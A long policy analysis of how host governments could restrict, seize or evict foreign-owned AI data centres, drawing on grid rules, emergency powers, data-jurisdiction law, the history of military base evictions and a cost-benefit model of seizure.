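A new Irish policy replaced the direction on 12 December 2025. Its strictest terms apply to sites that need at least 10 megavolt-amperes (roughly 10 megawatts), which include nearly all large commercial data centres. These sites must have new generation or storage, on site or nearby, that can meet all of their demand and sells into the wholesale market. They cannot increase their demand from the grid until that generation or storage is connected, according to Mondaq's *Ireland's Data Centre Connections*.

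At least 80 percent of the site's annual electricity must also come from additional renewable projects in the Republic of Ireland, and wind or solar farms that have had state support do not count. Developers have six years to get these projects running.

Like the direction before it, the December 2025 policy restricts new sites, and it covers only applications received after it took effect. Existing data centres kept their connections throughout. In mid-2025 Dublin had about 1,150 megawatts in operation, making it the second-largest data centre market in Europe.

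### Rules for sites that are already connected

In 2026 the CRU did start to restrict running sites, for an engineering reason. When the grid's voltage dips briefly, many data centres switch to backup power to protect their equipment. If they all switch at once, the grid loses hundreds of megawatts of demand and suddenly has too much electricity. The grid operators for Ireland and Northern Ireland estimate that they can safely lose at most 900 megawatts, according to Arthur Cox's *Energy Update* (2026). elDiarioAR's *Irlanda toma medidas ante el "significativo riesgo" de apagones* reported that a fault at a Dublin substation on 6 June cut demand by about 480 megawatts, or 52 percent of what data centres were using at the time.

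The regulator approved a rule on 22 September that requires new and existing large users on the transmission grid to stay connected through such faults. Few sites could comply when it took effect five weeks later, so most needed a temporary exemption. A data centre that gets one through the group process has 24 months to adapt, during which the exemption caps the average monthly demand of its non-compliant equipment. According to Mondaq's *Energy Update* (2026), a site that neither complies nor gets an exemption is in breach of its connection agreement. EirGrid has a separate procedure for instructing data centres to cut their demand.

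Arthur Cox thought it unusual for such rules to affect customers' entitlements under their connection agreements. The reason for the rules seems genuine, because the regulator, the CRU, had warned in its *Grid Code Modification MPID 345 and Compliance and Derogation Framework* of system-wide power cuts that the grid operator could not control. EU law also requires such measures to be proportionate and non-discriminatory.

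But American technology companies own most of the main data centres in Ireland, so even a neutral rule mostly affects foreign companies. A host state with worse motives could write a very similar rule, and the operators would have trouble proving those motives.

Britain may rewrite agreements with sites that are still waiting for a grid connection. In July 2026 the energy regulator, Ofgem, proposed in *Curate* (2026) that data centres in the queue pay a commitment fee and meet milestones. Its accompanying *Draft direction to electricity distribution licensees* (2026) would order local network companies to amend agreements already signed with some data centre customers. Those due to connect within six months would be exempt. The government and Ofgem also have powers to change connection arrangements more quickly until December 2028, according to CMS's *Spring 2026 update on further Demand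 Connection Reform for Data Centres* (2026).

The purpose is to remove speculative projects, and a serious foreign developer could well benefit from the shorter queue. But a signed British grid agreement does not guarantee that the terms will stay the same.

In most countries, operating data centres can lose power during a genuine shortage. Ofgem's *GC0176 Grid Code and DCRP/MP/25/06 Distribution Code proposed changes* (2026) approved a new procedure for rotating power cuts, which Britain adopted in August 2026. A 2025 Texas law requires new users of 75 megawatts or more to have equipment that lets the grid operator cut them off in an emergency. These powers are meant for cuts lasting hours or days, so a host state that used one to cut off a single foreign site for months would struggle to present it as rationing.

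### Taking control in an emergency

On paper, British ministers have broad emergency powers. Under the Civil Contingencies Act, they can make regulations to requisition or confiscate property, with or without compensation. The regulations need Parliament's approval within seven days and lapse after 30 days, though ministers can make new ones.

An American president has less power to seize a working business. In 1952 the Supreme Court held that President Truman could not take over the country's steel mills without authority from Congress, and the requisition powers in the original Defense Production Act expired the following year. The Act still lets the president put government orders ahead of other customers' orders. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act also lets the president freeze foreign-owned property after declaring a national emergency over a foreign threat. A freeze could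 stop a foreign operator from using or selling its data centre, but it would not transfer ownership to the government.

Governments rarely use powers like these against foreign-owned technology companies, but the Dutch government intervened in Nexperia, the company that had to give up the factory in Wales. Nexperia has its headquarters in Nijmegen and makes basic chips for cars and consumer electronics. The Chinese company Wingtech bought it in 2018.

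On 30 September 2025 the Dutch economy minister, Vincent Karremans, invoked the Goods Availability Act, a 1952 law that no minister had used before. The government believed that Nexperia's chief executive was improperly transferring assets, money and technology to a foreign entity (Government of the Netherlands, *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act*, 2025).

For up to a year, the order barred changes to Nexperia's assets, intellectual property, business activities and personnel, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025). The minister could block or reverse company decisions that might harm Nexperia's future as a Dutch and European business (Government of the Netherlands' *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act* (2025)). The order did not transfer ownership, stop production or require the state to run the company.

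A Dutch court took more control than the minister did. Members of Nexperia's board had asked the Enterprise Chamber of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal to investigate the company. The court suspended the chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, gave a temporary director the deciding vote, and put a trustee in charge of all but one of the shares. The Dutch government says it had no part in those measures.

China responded by blocking exports from Nexperia's plant there. Carmakers ran short of chips and Honda halted some production, according to The Independent's *Dutch court orders investigation into semiconductor chipmaker Nexperia*. China lifted the block after Presidents Trump and Xi met in late October. On 19 November Karremans suspended the order, which had lasted about seven weeks.

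The court's measures have lasted much longer. In February 2026 the judges ordered a formal investigation and kept Zhang suspended. On 11 November they confirmed that their appointed officials could explore long-term solutions for the company, and those officials are now asking investors about buying a majority or minority stake, as Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026) reports. Wingtech calls the plans expropriation, which the officials deny. Wingtech says it could be fined up to €300 million if it obstructs them.

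Dutch control never fully extended to China. The court-appointed officials say that Nexperia's Chinese subsidiaries have in effect separated from the rest of the group and that Wingtech now controls them. Wingtech argues that the November ruling has no legal effect in China. It has been suing Nexperia there, and in August a court in Dongguan froze 2.14 billion yuan of Nexperia's assets.

A host that took over a foreign data centre would have a similar problem with anything the operator kept elsewhere. It could appoint new managers for the building and the local company, but it could not make engineers at the foreign headquarters keep supporting the site. It might also need a different law, because the Dutch Act is about goods. Chips and servers are goods, but renting out time on them looks more like a service.

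### When two governments claim the same data

In 2013 American investigators got a warrant for a customer's emails that Microsoft was storing in Dublin. Microsoft refused to hand them over, and in 2016 an appeals court agreed that the warrant did not reach data in Ireland. The case was before the Supreme Court in March 2018 when Congress settled the question by passing the CLOUD Act, which applies wherever the provider stores the data.

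The Act gives providers one way to object. Under section 103, a provider can ask an American court to modify or cancel an order that conflicts with the law of a "qualifying foreign government", as Conventus Law explains. To qualify, a country needs an agreement with the United States under the Act, as Britain and Australia have. The provider can object this way only if the customer is a foreigner living outside the United States.

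Ireland has no such agreement, so a provider with data in Dublin would have to rely on international comity, the practice by which courts take other countries' interests into account. This is much less certain than a statutory right, because the judge would weigh matters such as the customer's nationality, the host's security interests and whether investigators could get the same data through a mutual legal assistance treaty, under which governments collect evidence for each other.

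By contrast, Article 32 of the EU Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, requires cloud providers to prevent foreign governments from getting non-personal data held in the EU where that would conflict with EU or national law. A foreign order is enforceable if it rests on an international agreement. Without one, the provider may comply only if the foreign legal system meets several conditions, such as requiring orders to be specific, reasoned and proportionate, and allowing a court to review the provider's objections. Even then, the provider should hand over as little data as possible. The EU's data protection regulation has a separate rule for personal data.

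Suppose a European AI developer keeps its model weights with an American cloud company in Dublin, and an American court orders the company to hand them over. The company risks contempt of court in the United States if it refuses and penalties in Ireland if it complies. It might avoid both if the American procedure meets the conditions in Article 32. An ordinary criminal warrant might well meet them, but an intelligence order that the company is not allowed to disclose would be less likely to.

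The Data Act also lets European public bodies demand data from private companies in a public emergency. So a foreign operator in Dublin may have to give European authorities some of the data it must keep from its own government.

Both laws cover data, and neither gives a government the right to switch off the machines. Other laws may, as in June 2026, when an American order led Anthropic to withdraw two of its models. According to A&O Shearman, Microsoft has promised to go to court if anyone orders it to suspend its European cloud operations, and it has set up a board of European nationals to oversee them. The promise is probably sincere, since Microsoft has a large European business to protect, but the company could lose the case.

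### How much foreign compute is within American reach?

The study of 775 projects is the best available attempt to count how often such overlaps could arise. Richardson and colleagues published it in conference proceedings in July 2026, nearly two years after they stopped collecting data. They used an AI search tool to look for projects in 193 countries, checked the results by hand, and found some in 123. For each project they recorded who operated it, who paid for it and about 24 other details. The planned and existing investment came to $360 billion.

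American companies operated 48 percent of the projects by investment value. Companies from the host country operated 11 percent, and Chinese companies operated 5 percent, mostly inside China. Among projects with an identifiable operator, the American share was about 75 percent.

The researchers use this to estimate how much of the world's compute the United States could claim some jurisdiction over. They start from an industry estimate that 54 percent of capacity is in the United States. Adding 48 percent of the remaining 46 percent gives about 76 percent. The same calculation for AI data centres gives 80 percent.

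These totals are less reliable than the 48 percent they depend on. The 54 percent figure comes from a count of the hyperscalers' data centres, while the 775 projects include small government facilities and some that may never be built. Investment is also a rough measure of compute, because land, labour and imported equipment cost more in some countries than in others. The researchers searched for "sovereign compute projects", which probably turned up more state-backed sites and fewer ordinary commercial ones than a random sample would have. They call the result an initial estimate, which seems right.

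The broad finding is still hard to dismiss, because American companies would have the largest identified share even if every unattributed project turned out to have a local operator. A government that pays for a national data centre and hires an American company to run it keeps all the powers in the table over the site, but the US government can then press its own claims through that company. Hiring a local operator would remove that link, but every AI project in the study with published details of its processors used American-designed chips.

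## What happened when hosts told foreign military bases to leave?

Large AI data centres are too new for hosts to have evicted many of them, but military bases have a much longer record. Like these data centres, bases are expensive, valuable to a foreign government and built on land that another state controls. Since the Second World War, a good number of hosts have told American forces to leave, and the forces have nearly always left.

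### How often hosts evict

*Access Granted* (Pettyjohn and Kavanagh 2016), a study for the American research organisation RAND, gives the fullest count of changes to American basing agreements that were at least partly against Washington's wishes. It covers the period up to 2014 and excludes protests and speeches that changed nothing. It lists 17 evictions, 57 restrictions and 38 increases in what the United States had to pay. On 18 occasions the United States paid more and got fewer rights.

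That is about one eviction every four years across the whole American network. Estimating the chance that a particular host will evict would also require the number of hosts each year.

An eviction in this count is any case in which a host ended an agreement early or let it expire. Some of the classifications are debatable. The list includes Turkey in 1975, when the government shut down most American operations in response to an arms embargo but kept Incirlik Air Base open for NATO purposes. It also includes Saudi Arabia in 2003, although the same study says elsewhere that the United States decided to leave because of growing restrictions.

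Restrictions were more than three times as common as evictions. Hosts shortened leases, demanded a say over new missions, asserted their own jurisdiction, banned certain kinds of forces, or cut the number of troops and sites. Most of these restrictions have an obvious equivalent for a data centre. For example, a host could insist on approving new uses or cap the site's power.

Hard bargaining was a poor predictor of eviction. Between 1970 and 1990, the Philippines, Greece, Turkey, Spain and Portugal accounted for 33 of the 49 challenges to American access, but Greece, Spain and Portugal never evicted the Americans.

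A host can also let a base stay but refuse a particular use of it. Pettyjohn and Kavanagh collected 1,126 American requests to use foreign territory for a specific operation, and hosts granted 1,014 of them without restrictions. This somewhat overstates hosts' willingness, because American officials sometimes don't ask when they expect a refusal. Having a permanent base in the country did not make approval more likely. Hosts were most reluctant about limited strikes, apparently because the target would survive and could retaliate against them. A Gulf government that has already seen Iran attack data centres might be reluctant for the same reason to let a cluster on its territory help plan American strikes.

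### Does the host's regime matter?

The political scientist Alexander Cooley argues in *Base Politics* (2008) that established democracies are the most dependable hosts for foreign bases, countries moving towards democracy are the least dependable, and authoritarian states are in between. In an established democracy, an elected government has usually approved the agreement and officials run it as routine business. A country that has just got rid of a dictator inherits an agreement the dictator signed, and new politicians can win votes by attacking it. Authoritarian rulers mostly reopen the terms when they want money or other concessions.

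Pettyjohn and Kavanagh accept most of this but rank authoritarian states as the least reliable hosts. A dictator can change policy suddenly, and the agreement often ends when the dictator loses power. The trouble that comes with democratisation, by contrast, tends to pass. After military rule ended in Greece in 1974, the American bases dominated the country's relations with the United States for nearly a decade, but by 1989 a leading politician could campaign on keeping the agreement.

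The RAND study gives dates for its examples of each kind of host, which allows a rough comparison.

| Type of host | Years of hosting in the examples | Evictions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authoritarian | About 248 | 6 | One every 41 years |
| Democratising | About 137 | 4 | One every 34 years |
| Established democracy | About 188 | 2 | One every 94 years |

The two highest eviction rates are too close to settle the disagreement between Cooley and RAND. Established democracies look safer. If eviction rates stayed constant, an authoritarian host would have about a one-in-five chance of evicting a foreign military within ten years, compared with one in ten for an established democracy. These figures are probably too high, because the examples include most of the evictions but leave out many hosts that never evicted anyone.

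Neither of the two evictions by democracies is clear-cut, either. The US withdrawal from Panama ended on a schedule the two countries had agreed in 1977. France was a democracy throughout, but the Fourth Republic, which signed most of the base agreements, collapsed in 1958, before the eviction.

Pettyjohn and Kavanagh also sort hosts by motive. "Transactional" hosts want money or weapons, "mutual defence" hosts share an enemy with the United States, and "enduring partners" keep the bases after the original reason has gone. They find enduring partners the most reliable, but this is close to circular, since a host is only classed as one if it has kept the bases. The distinction between the other two is more useful. Six of the authoritarian states in the study revoked American access completely, and most of those were transactional hosts.

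The study classes the United Arab Emirates (UAE) as an authoritarian host with a shared enemy. It scores each country by the worse of its two ratings, so the UAE counts as high-risk even though it hosted American forces throughout the period. Saudi Arabia is the only country that appears twice on the eviction list.

### Five evictions

| | Exit terms | Who acted | Reasons | Time allowed | Left behind |
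|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France, 1966 | Disputed; Washington said most agreements lasted as long as the North Atlantic Treaty | President Charles de Gaulle | Stated: full sovereignty. Likely: also independence from American command | About a year | Airfields, depots, barracks |
| Philippines, 1991–92 | Fixed term to September 1991, then a year's notice | The Senate, then the government | Stated: sovereignty, nuclear weapons. Likely: also the price and the end of the Cold War | A year | Clark Air Base, the port and airfield at Subic Bay |
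| Uzbekistan, 2005 | 180 days' notice | President Islam Karimov's government | Stated: the base's limited purpose, unpaid costs. Likely: American criticism of a massacre | 180 days | A former Soviet air base |
| Kyrgyzstan, 2014 | One-year terms, renewable up to five years; 180 days' notice | President Almazbek Atambayev and parliament | Stated: no foreign troops at a civilian airport. Likely: also Russian influence | Just over a year | Buildings and equipment |
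| Niger, 2024 | Unclear; the agreement was an exchange of notes | A military junta | Stated: sovereignty, an unequal deal. Likely: also a turn towards Russia | None at first, then about six months | Two air bases, possibly some hardware |

The United States did not use force to stay in any of these countries, and no international court ruled on whether the evictions were lawful.

France had probably the weakest legal case of the five. De Gaulle kept France in the North Atlantic Treaty but withdrew it from NATO's integrated command, and gave foreign forces until 1 April 1967 to leave. The Americans objected that most of the base agreements had years to run. France answered that circumstances had changed since it signed them, an argument that the International Court of Justice later rejected in the dispute over the Danube dams. The American forces left anyway, and NATO's military headquarters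 moved to Belgium.

In the Philippines, the president and the Senate disagreed. President Corazon Aquino had negotiated a new treaty that would have let the Americans stay at Subic Bay for ten more years, for about $203 million a year. The 1987 constitution required two-thirds of the Senate to approve the treaty, but in September 1991 senators rejected it by 12 to 11. The two governments then failed to agree on a slower withdrawal, and the Philippine government gave the Americans a year's notice to leave. Clark Air Base had already closed after the eruption of Mount Pinatubo buried it in ash that June.

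This case is relevant to any operator that has only the president's support. It also helps explain why Jacob Helberg wanted investments at New Clark City to outlast administrations.

Uzbekistan expelled American forces under the same president who had admitted them. Islam Karimov let the United States use the air base at Karshi-Khanabad after the attacks of September 2001. In May 2005, Uzbek security forces killed hundreds of people in the city of Andijan, and the United States joined calls for an independent investigation. At the end of July, the Uzbek government gave the Americans 180 days' notice to leave, and the last of their forces left in November, well before the deadline.

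Kyrgyzstan twice told the United States to leave its base at Manas airport. President Kurmanbek Bakiyev first announced the closure in February 2009, just as Russia was promising Kyrgyzstan about $2 billion in loans and aid, and parliament voted to end the agreement. In June the United States agreed to raise its rent from $17.4 million to $60 million a year, and the base stayed open as a "transit centre". Almazbek Atambayev, who became president in 2011, said that the new agreement would not continue past 2014, and the base closed that year. A host can therefore order a base to close in order to get a higher rent, and the foreign government may not know whether the host actually wants it to leave.

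### Niger's immediate eviction

In March 2024 a spokesman for Niger's junta, Colonel Amadou Abdramane, went on national television and revoked the agreement on American personnel "with immediate effect", as The Intercept (2024) reported. The junta had taken power in a coup the previous July and had already forced French troops out.

Abdramane complained that Niger did not know how many Americans were in the country or what equipment they had. He also said the Americans had no obligation to help when Niger asked for support against militants, according to Arab News' *Niger revokes military accord with US, junta spokesperson says*. The junta also complained that the Americans did not share intelligence from their drone flights and were pressing Niger to break off contacts with Russia, according to the Polish Institute of International Affairs (PISM, 2024). The American delegation that visited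 just before the announcement seems to have made things worse. The headline of DW's *Niger severs ties with US Army over 'condescending attitude'* (2024) refers to the complaint about the delegation's manner.

The Americans took about six months to leave Niger. The two militaries agreed on conditions for the withdrawal on 19 May, and the Americans left their base in the capital on 7 July and the larger one near Agadez on 5 August. They completed the withdrawal in mid-September, according to U.S. Africa Command's *U.S. Withdrawal from Niger completed* (2024). FlightGlobal reported that Niger cleared American military aircraft to enter its airspace and land for the evacuation. The Pentagon planned to remove all lethal and sensitive equipment but said it might leave some hardware that was too difficult or costly to fly out.

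The base near Agadez had cost the United States about $100 million, according to Inquirer's *Niger breaks off military cooperation with US*. Despite that spending, the United States could use the base only for as long as Niger allowed it. U.S. Africa Command's *The U.S. Department of Defense and the Ministry of National Defense* (2024) calls it a Nigerien base that the United States had "improved".

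The legal position is harder to establish. The two governments completed the agreement through an exchange of notes in January 2013, according to the catalogue record for *Agreement between the United States of America and Niger*. Afrolegends' *The Military Treaty at the Heart of Niger’s Breakup with the US*, a blog post hostile to the deal, reproduces parts of it. The excerpts give American personnel the same immunities as an embassy's technical staff and bar Niger from inspecting what they import. These generous terms protected the Americans only while the agreement lasted.

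The blog also reports Abdramane's claim that the drone base rested on a verbal agreement. If so, Niger could probably have withdrawn its permission at any time, as Congo did with Ugandan troops. If the written agreement governed the base and had no exit clause, Niger would have owed at least twelve months' notice, assuming it could end the agreement unilaterally at all. The question mattered little after the deal in May, because both governments had agreed to the withdrawal.

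### Cutting the power at Incirlik

A host can disrupt a foreign base without expelling the foreign forces, as Turkey did at Incirlik Air Base in July 2016. After a failed coup in which plotters used tanker aircraft from the base to refuel their fighter jets, the authorities closed the surrounding airspace, cut off the base's external electricity and arrested its Turkish commander. American flights against the Islamic State group resumed within about two days, but the base ran on generators for around a week.

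The Turkish government had an obvious security reason for doing this and may not have been targeting the Americans, but the effect on the base was the same. Pettyjohn and Kavanagh's method would miss this episode because they tracked changes to agreements, and the agreement here did not change. Their count of restrictions and evictions therefore probably understates how often hosts have interfered with bases in practice.

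### Diego Garcia and the disputed landlord

No one with a claim to Diego Garcia has told the military base there to leave. Mauritius wants sovereignty over the island but is willing to let the base stay. Britain separated the Chagos Archipelago, which includes Diego Garcia, from Mauritius in 1965, three years before Mauritian independence. In 2019 the International Court of Justice advised that Britain should end its administration of the islands as rapidly as possible.

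The opinion was not binding, and Britain could have ignored it. E-IR's *Chagos Deal Is Done* (2025) describes why ministers thought this too risky. Further rulings might have threatened the base's satellite communications, which depend on access to radio spectrum through a UN body. Contractors might have refused to go there for fear of Mauritian lawsuits, and flights could have faced problems under international aviation rules. These threats were indirect, and it is hard to know how serious they were. A foreign data centre would have similar weak points if two parties claimed the land under it, since its lenders, insurers and suppliers would have to worry about dealing with the wrong party.

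Under the May 2025 treaty, Britain would recognise Mauritian sovereignty and pay for a 99-year right to run the base, which the parties could extend by 40 years. Britain would pay £165 million a year for the first three years and £120 million a year after that (Lynch, *Andy Burnham wants progress on Chagos Islands stalemate*). It would also put £40 million into a trust fund for Chagossians and pay £45 million a year for 25 years towards development in Mauritius (Library of Congress, 2025). Nobody could build within 24 nautical miles of the island without British approval.

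The treaty then met opposition in London and Washington. British Conservatives argued that ratifying it would breach the 1966 agreement with the United States, but Chatham House thinks they misread the agreement. President Trump called the treaty a "terrible deal". In April 2026 the British government shelved the bill to implement the treaty because the United States had not exchanged the letters needed to amend the 1966 agreement, The News reported. That month a minister told the House of Commons that the status quo was untenable, according to Parallel Parliament's *Diego Garcia Military Base and British Indian Ocean Territory Bill* (2026).

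As of early December the treaty is still not in force. Andy Burnham, who became prime minister in July, has suggested borrowing from the Greenland deal, which gave the United States more military control while Denmark kept sovereignty. Burnham and the Mauritian prime minister, Navin Ramgoolam, agreed in November to work on a shared plan by the end of the year. Two weeks later Ramgoolam told parliament that Mauritius would not wait indefinitely and was considering all its options under international law, according to allAfrica's *L'île réclame des actes et se prépare à une bataille juridique* (2026). Mauritius's foreign minister repeated the end-of-year deadline in late November, in an interview with the Indian news agency ANI that Asianet Newsable carried.

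A long lease can fail because of a party other than the host. Britain and Mauritius both signed the agreement meant to secure the base, but objections from the United States, the base's main user, have held it up. An agreement for an AI campus that involves a host, an operator and an exporting state could stall in the same way.

### The political routes to withdrawal

A change of government is the most familiar threat to a foreign base. After Muammar Gaddafi overthrew King Idris of Libya in 1969, he quickly expelled the Americans from Wheelus Air Base. Niger's junta ordered foreign troops out within eight months of its coup. Expelling a base is an easy way for a new government to distinguish itself from the old one, and if the old one was unpopular, people may partly blame the foreigners who paid it.

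Before Gaddafi took power, pressure from Egypt had already led Idris to promise to end the American presence. Pettyjohn and Kavanagh describe how President Gamal Abdel Nasser used Cairo Radio and other outlets to attack Arab monarchies that hosted foreign bases. Saudi Arabia let the American lease at Dhahran expire in 1962 after deciding that it did too much political damage. In February 1964 Nasser denounced foreign bases in a speech, and within days Idris said that Libya would not renew its agreement. During the 1967 war Nasser claimed that American jets in Libya were secretly helping Israel, and riots broke out in Tripoli.

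An outside power can also offer money, as Russia did in Kyrgyzstan, or threaten retaliation. During the Vietnam War, China warned Japan that it could strike back on Japanese territory if American forces bombed China, but the warning failed to get the bases closed. A rival of the United States could use any of these methods against a data centre, and its case would be strongest if the site served the American military.

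Elected politicians tend to act when an agreement is up for renewal. The Philippine Senate could act because the old agreement had a fixed term, and Kyrgyzstan chose to let its agreement end at the five-year limit. Opponents can campaign around a renewal date, and they only need to block a new agreement, which is easier than breaking an old one. Investors therefore have a reason to want long leases, even if they expect to replace the chips several times during the lease.

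Sometimes a host tells a foreign base to leave because the two countries no longer want the same things. France no longer wanted its defence to depend on American command, and Kyrgyzstan had less reason to host a supply base as the war in Afghanistan wound down. A quarrel over something other than the base can also lead a host to close it, as happened in Uzbekistan.

Saudi Arabia and the Philippines both evicted American forces but let them return when another threat worried them more than the American presence did. Saudi Arabia did so in 1990, after Iraq invaded Kuwait. The Philippines began hosting them again around the turn of the century, though without the old permanent bases.

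### How far does the comparison hold for data centres?

A data centre has no troops, so it avoids a common source of local opposition to foreign bases. Soldiers commit crimes and military aircraft crash. In 1995 American servicemen raped a schoolgirl on Okinawa, and the outcry led the United States to agree to reduce its bases there. A data centre employs few people, most of whom can be local. Residents may still resent the noise or the demand for water and electricity, but these complaints are less likely to become a national issue unless the site gets legal immunities like those the Americans sought at New Clark City.

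In the five evictions, having troops at a base did little to help the foreign state keep it. The main exception is Guantánamo Bay, where the United States has stayed against Cuba's wishes. Few governments would station troops at a commercial data centre in a friendly country, so an operator should assume that it will have to leave if the host insists.

Revenue should make data centre hosts more patient. A base's owner spends money to run it and pays the host rent, while a data centre earns money from customers and can share some of it with the host through taxes, power purchases or joint ownership. The UAE is investing in the Abu Dhabi campus, whereas none of the hosts invested in the five evicted bases. But revenue also gives hosts a reason to renegotiate. Frank Nash, a Pentagon official in the 1950s, noted that when one host got a better price, others heard about it and wanted the same.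 Most data centre hosts are transactional in RAND's sense, so the most likely problem is that they will demand better terms.

The host's leverage also depends on how easily the guest can go elsewhere. The United States needed Manas because it was near Afghanistan, and only a few countries could offer a substitute. AI training rarely depends on location in that way, and an operator with spare capacity can move some other work within hours. This weakens the host's threat to evict. Pettyjohn and Kavanagh advise the United States to seek access from several countries at once for much the same reason. The advice works less well for the largest clusters, since there may be no unused gigawatt-scale site to move to.

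A data centre is much more vulnerable to a power cut than an air base. Incirlik could run on generators for a week because an air base needs relatively little power. A one-gigawatt data centre running on diesel generators at full load would burn roughly 6 million litres a day, which would take about 200 tanker lorries to deliver on the host's roads. Its own gas turbines would help only while the gas supply continued. The host could therefore probably stop most of the data centre's work in a day without sending anyone onto the site.

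Hosts probably have less reason to evict a data centre than a base, but they would find it easier. The notice periods given to bases are also a less reliable guide to how much time a data centre would get. The hosts in all five cases wanted the Americans gone and had little to gain from keeping their aircraft, so they gave them time to remove their equipment. A government that wanted its own AI capacity might prefer to keep the chips when the foreign operator left.

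## What would lead a host to withdraw, and what holds it back?

A government can keep a foreign operator's chips only after the operator has installed them. Raymond Vernon, an American economist, called the general problem the obsolescing bargain in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), a book about multinational companies. Before a mining company invests, it can go elsewhere, so the host offers generous terms. Once the company has dug the mine, it cannot move it. By then everyone knows that the ore is there, local officials have learned how the business works, and the original terms look too generous. Chile's government first taxed the American copper companies more heavily, then bought majority stakes in their mines in the late 1960s, and nationalised the mines in 1971.

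### Why chips change the bargain

A data centre's land, buildings and substation fit Vernon's theory well, since they last for decades and nobody can move them. The chips fit it badly because they fall behind newer ones within a few years, and the big cloud companies usually write off their servers over five or six years. The operator therefore has to decide every few years whether to bring in expensive new hardware, and each time it regains some of the leverage it had before it built anything.

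The host also needs software and models from abroad. The Gulf's chips are American, as is much of the software that runs on them, according to EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war* (2026). A copper mine keeps most of its value after the foreign company leaves if someone local can run it, but a cluster of chips loses value every year whoever runs it, and probably faster without updates and spare parts.

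In 1987, the political scientist Stephen Kobrin tested Vernon's theory on manufacturing in developing countries. He concluded that where technology keeps changing, the investor's bargaining position with the host weakens slowly or not at all. AI compute seems closer to that kind of manufacturing than to copper mining.

### Agreements with gaps in them

Alexander Cooley's work on military bases compared democratic and authoritarian hosts. His later book with Hendrik Spruyt, *Contracting States* (2009), is about deals between governments. It uses the economists' idea of an incomplete contract, one that doesn't provide for everything that might happen. When something unforeseen comes up, the outcome depends on who has the "residual rights of control", the right to decide whatever the contract left open.

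States often leave gaps in their agreements on purpose, because settling every question in advance would prevent any agreement. When Algeria became independent in 1962, France was to keep the naval base at Mers-el-Kébir for 15 years and retained a privileged position in Saharan oil. France gave up the base in 1968, and in 1971 Algeria took majority control of the French oil companies' operations there. The host tends to gain from the gaps over time, because it controls the territory and the guest has spent money on things it cannot use elsewhere.

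Agreements on AI compute are likely to have large gaps. Negotiators in 2025 could hardly have specified what should happen if the models on a site became able to break into other countries' computer systems, or who should pay to defend the site against drones. Each government can use these gaps against the other, because the two split the residual rights. The host decides what the contract left open about land and electricity, while the United States decides a good deal about the chips, even after delivery. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that, under a rule of November 2026, chips already installed in a foreign data centre can come under a new licence requirement if the operator starts renting them to different customers.

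### When would withdrawal pay?

A host gains by withdrawing when

G > B × [1 − (1 + r)^−n]/r + C

G is what the host gains immediately, B is the yearly benefit of letting the arrangement continue, and n is the number of years left. The discount rate r measures how much less the government values money next year than money now. The expression in brackets, divided by r, converts n yearly payments into a single equivalent sum today. C is the cost of retaliation and compensation.

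A 1 gigawatt (GW) campus could cost a foreign operator about $30 billion, which is the Small Wars Journal (2026) figure for Stargate UAE, planned at that size. The National's *Trump's threat on AI data centres could be an opportunity* (2026) gives "more than $30 billion" for the whole 5 GW campus around it. Spread over 5 GW at the ratio of chips to power in Humain's order, that would be less than $20,000 per chip, including the buildings, so the figure more likely covers only the first gigawatt.

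The National also reports that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, estimates that Nvidia receives about 40 percent of the major cloud providers' capital spending and about 80 percent of other AI infrastructure operators' capital spending. At 60 percent, midway between the two, $18 billion would go to chips and related hardware and $12 billion to everything else.

The remaining numbers are assumptions:

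- The host acts after two years, with ten left on the agreement. If the chips lose their value evenly over five years and the rest of the site over twenty, the campus is then worth $21.6 billion.
- The host can get only half of that value out of it, because it lacks the operator's staff, software and customers. G is therefore $10.8 billion.
- The host had been earning $1 billion a year from taxes, rent and profit on electricity. At a discount rate of 10 percent, ten years of that are worth $6.1 billion.
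- Other foreign investors take fright, which costs the host $2 billion.
- The host pays no compensation.

Suppose one host plans to add four gigawatts of foreign chips, starting in three years, and expects each gigawatt to bring in $1 billion a year for ten years. If the home state retaliates by refusing export licences, the host loses income with a present value of $18.5 billion. A second host that has no such plan, or can get its chips elsewhere, would not face this loss.

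| $ billion | Host that needs new foreign chips | Host that does not |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate gain (G) | 10.8 | 10.8 |
| Lost yearly benefits | 6.1 | 6.1 |
| Lost expansion | 18.5 | 0 |
| Other lost investment | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Total cost | 26.6 | 8.1 |
| Net result of withdrawing | −15.8 | +2.7 |

The host that needs new chips loses heavily, and would still lose if it could use the campus as well as the operator did. The host that doesn't need new chips gains slightly. That gain disappears if it has to pay more than about an eighth of the campus's value in compensation. It also disappears if the host gets less than 38 percent of that value, which could easily happen if the operator could disable the chips from abroad.

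Few real countries belong in the right-hand column. A government that wants to run a captured cluster probably has ambitions in AI, so it will want newer chips later. A government with no such ambitions has little use for the cluster, so its G is much smaller than $10.8 billion. An operator has more reason to worry about a host that wants the chips and has another supplier. According to EnterpriseAM, no rival yet matches Nvidia's Blackwell chips for training, and chips from AMD and Qualcomm need the same American approvals. China could become that other supplier if its chips improved and it had enough of them to export.

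The host's incentive to seize the campus also depends on timing. Suppose the host with another supplier waits until year five, when the original chips are worn out. Seizure would then bring in $4.5 billion and cost $6.9 billion. If the operator has just installed another $18 billion of chips, the gain rises to $13.5 billion. An operator is therefore most exposed right after it replaces its hardware, and one that has begun to distrust its host can protect itself by letting the old chips age. The operator has a similar problem near the end of the agreement, when the host has few years of income left to lose. The operator will probably want a renewal before it pays for its last set of chips.

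The threat to withhold chips works only if the host also believes it will be supplied if it cooperates. A host that expects to lose access anyway has no reason to protect it. With these numbers, the host that needs new chips would gain by withdrawing if it saw less than about a 14 percent chance of getting them by staying on good terms. Because that threshold is low, American policy can be fairly erratic before the threat stops working.

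### Export licences

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, controls exports of advanced chips. In July 2026 it gave the UAE the best access to them in the Gulf. The rule, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), lets Emirati government agencies and a list of approved companies receive the chips without a licence, while everyone else in the country still needs one.

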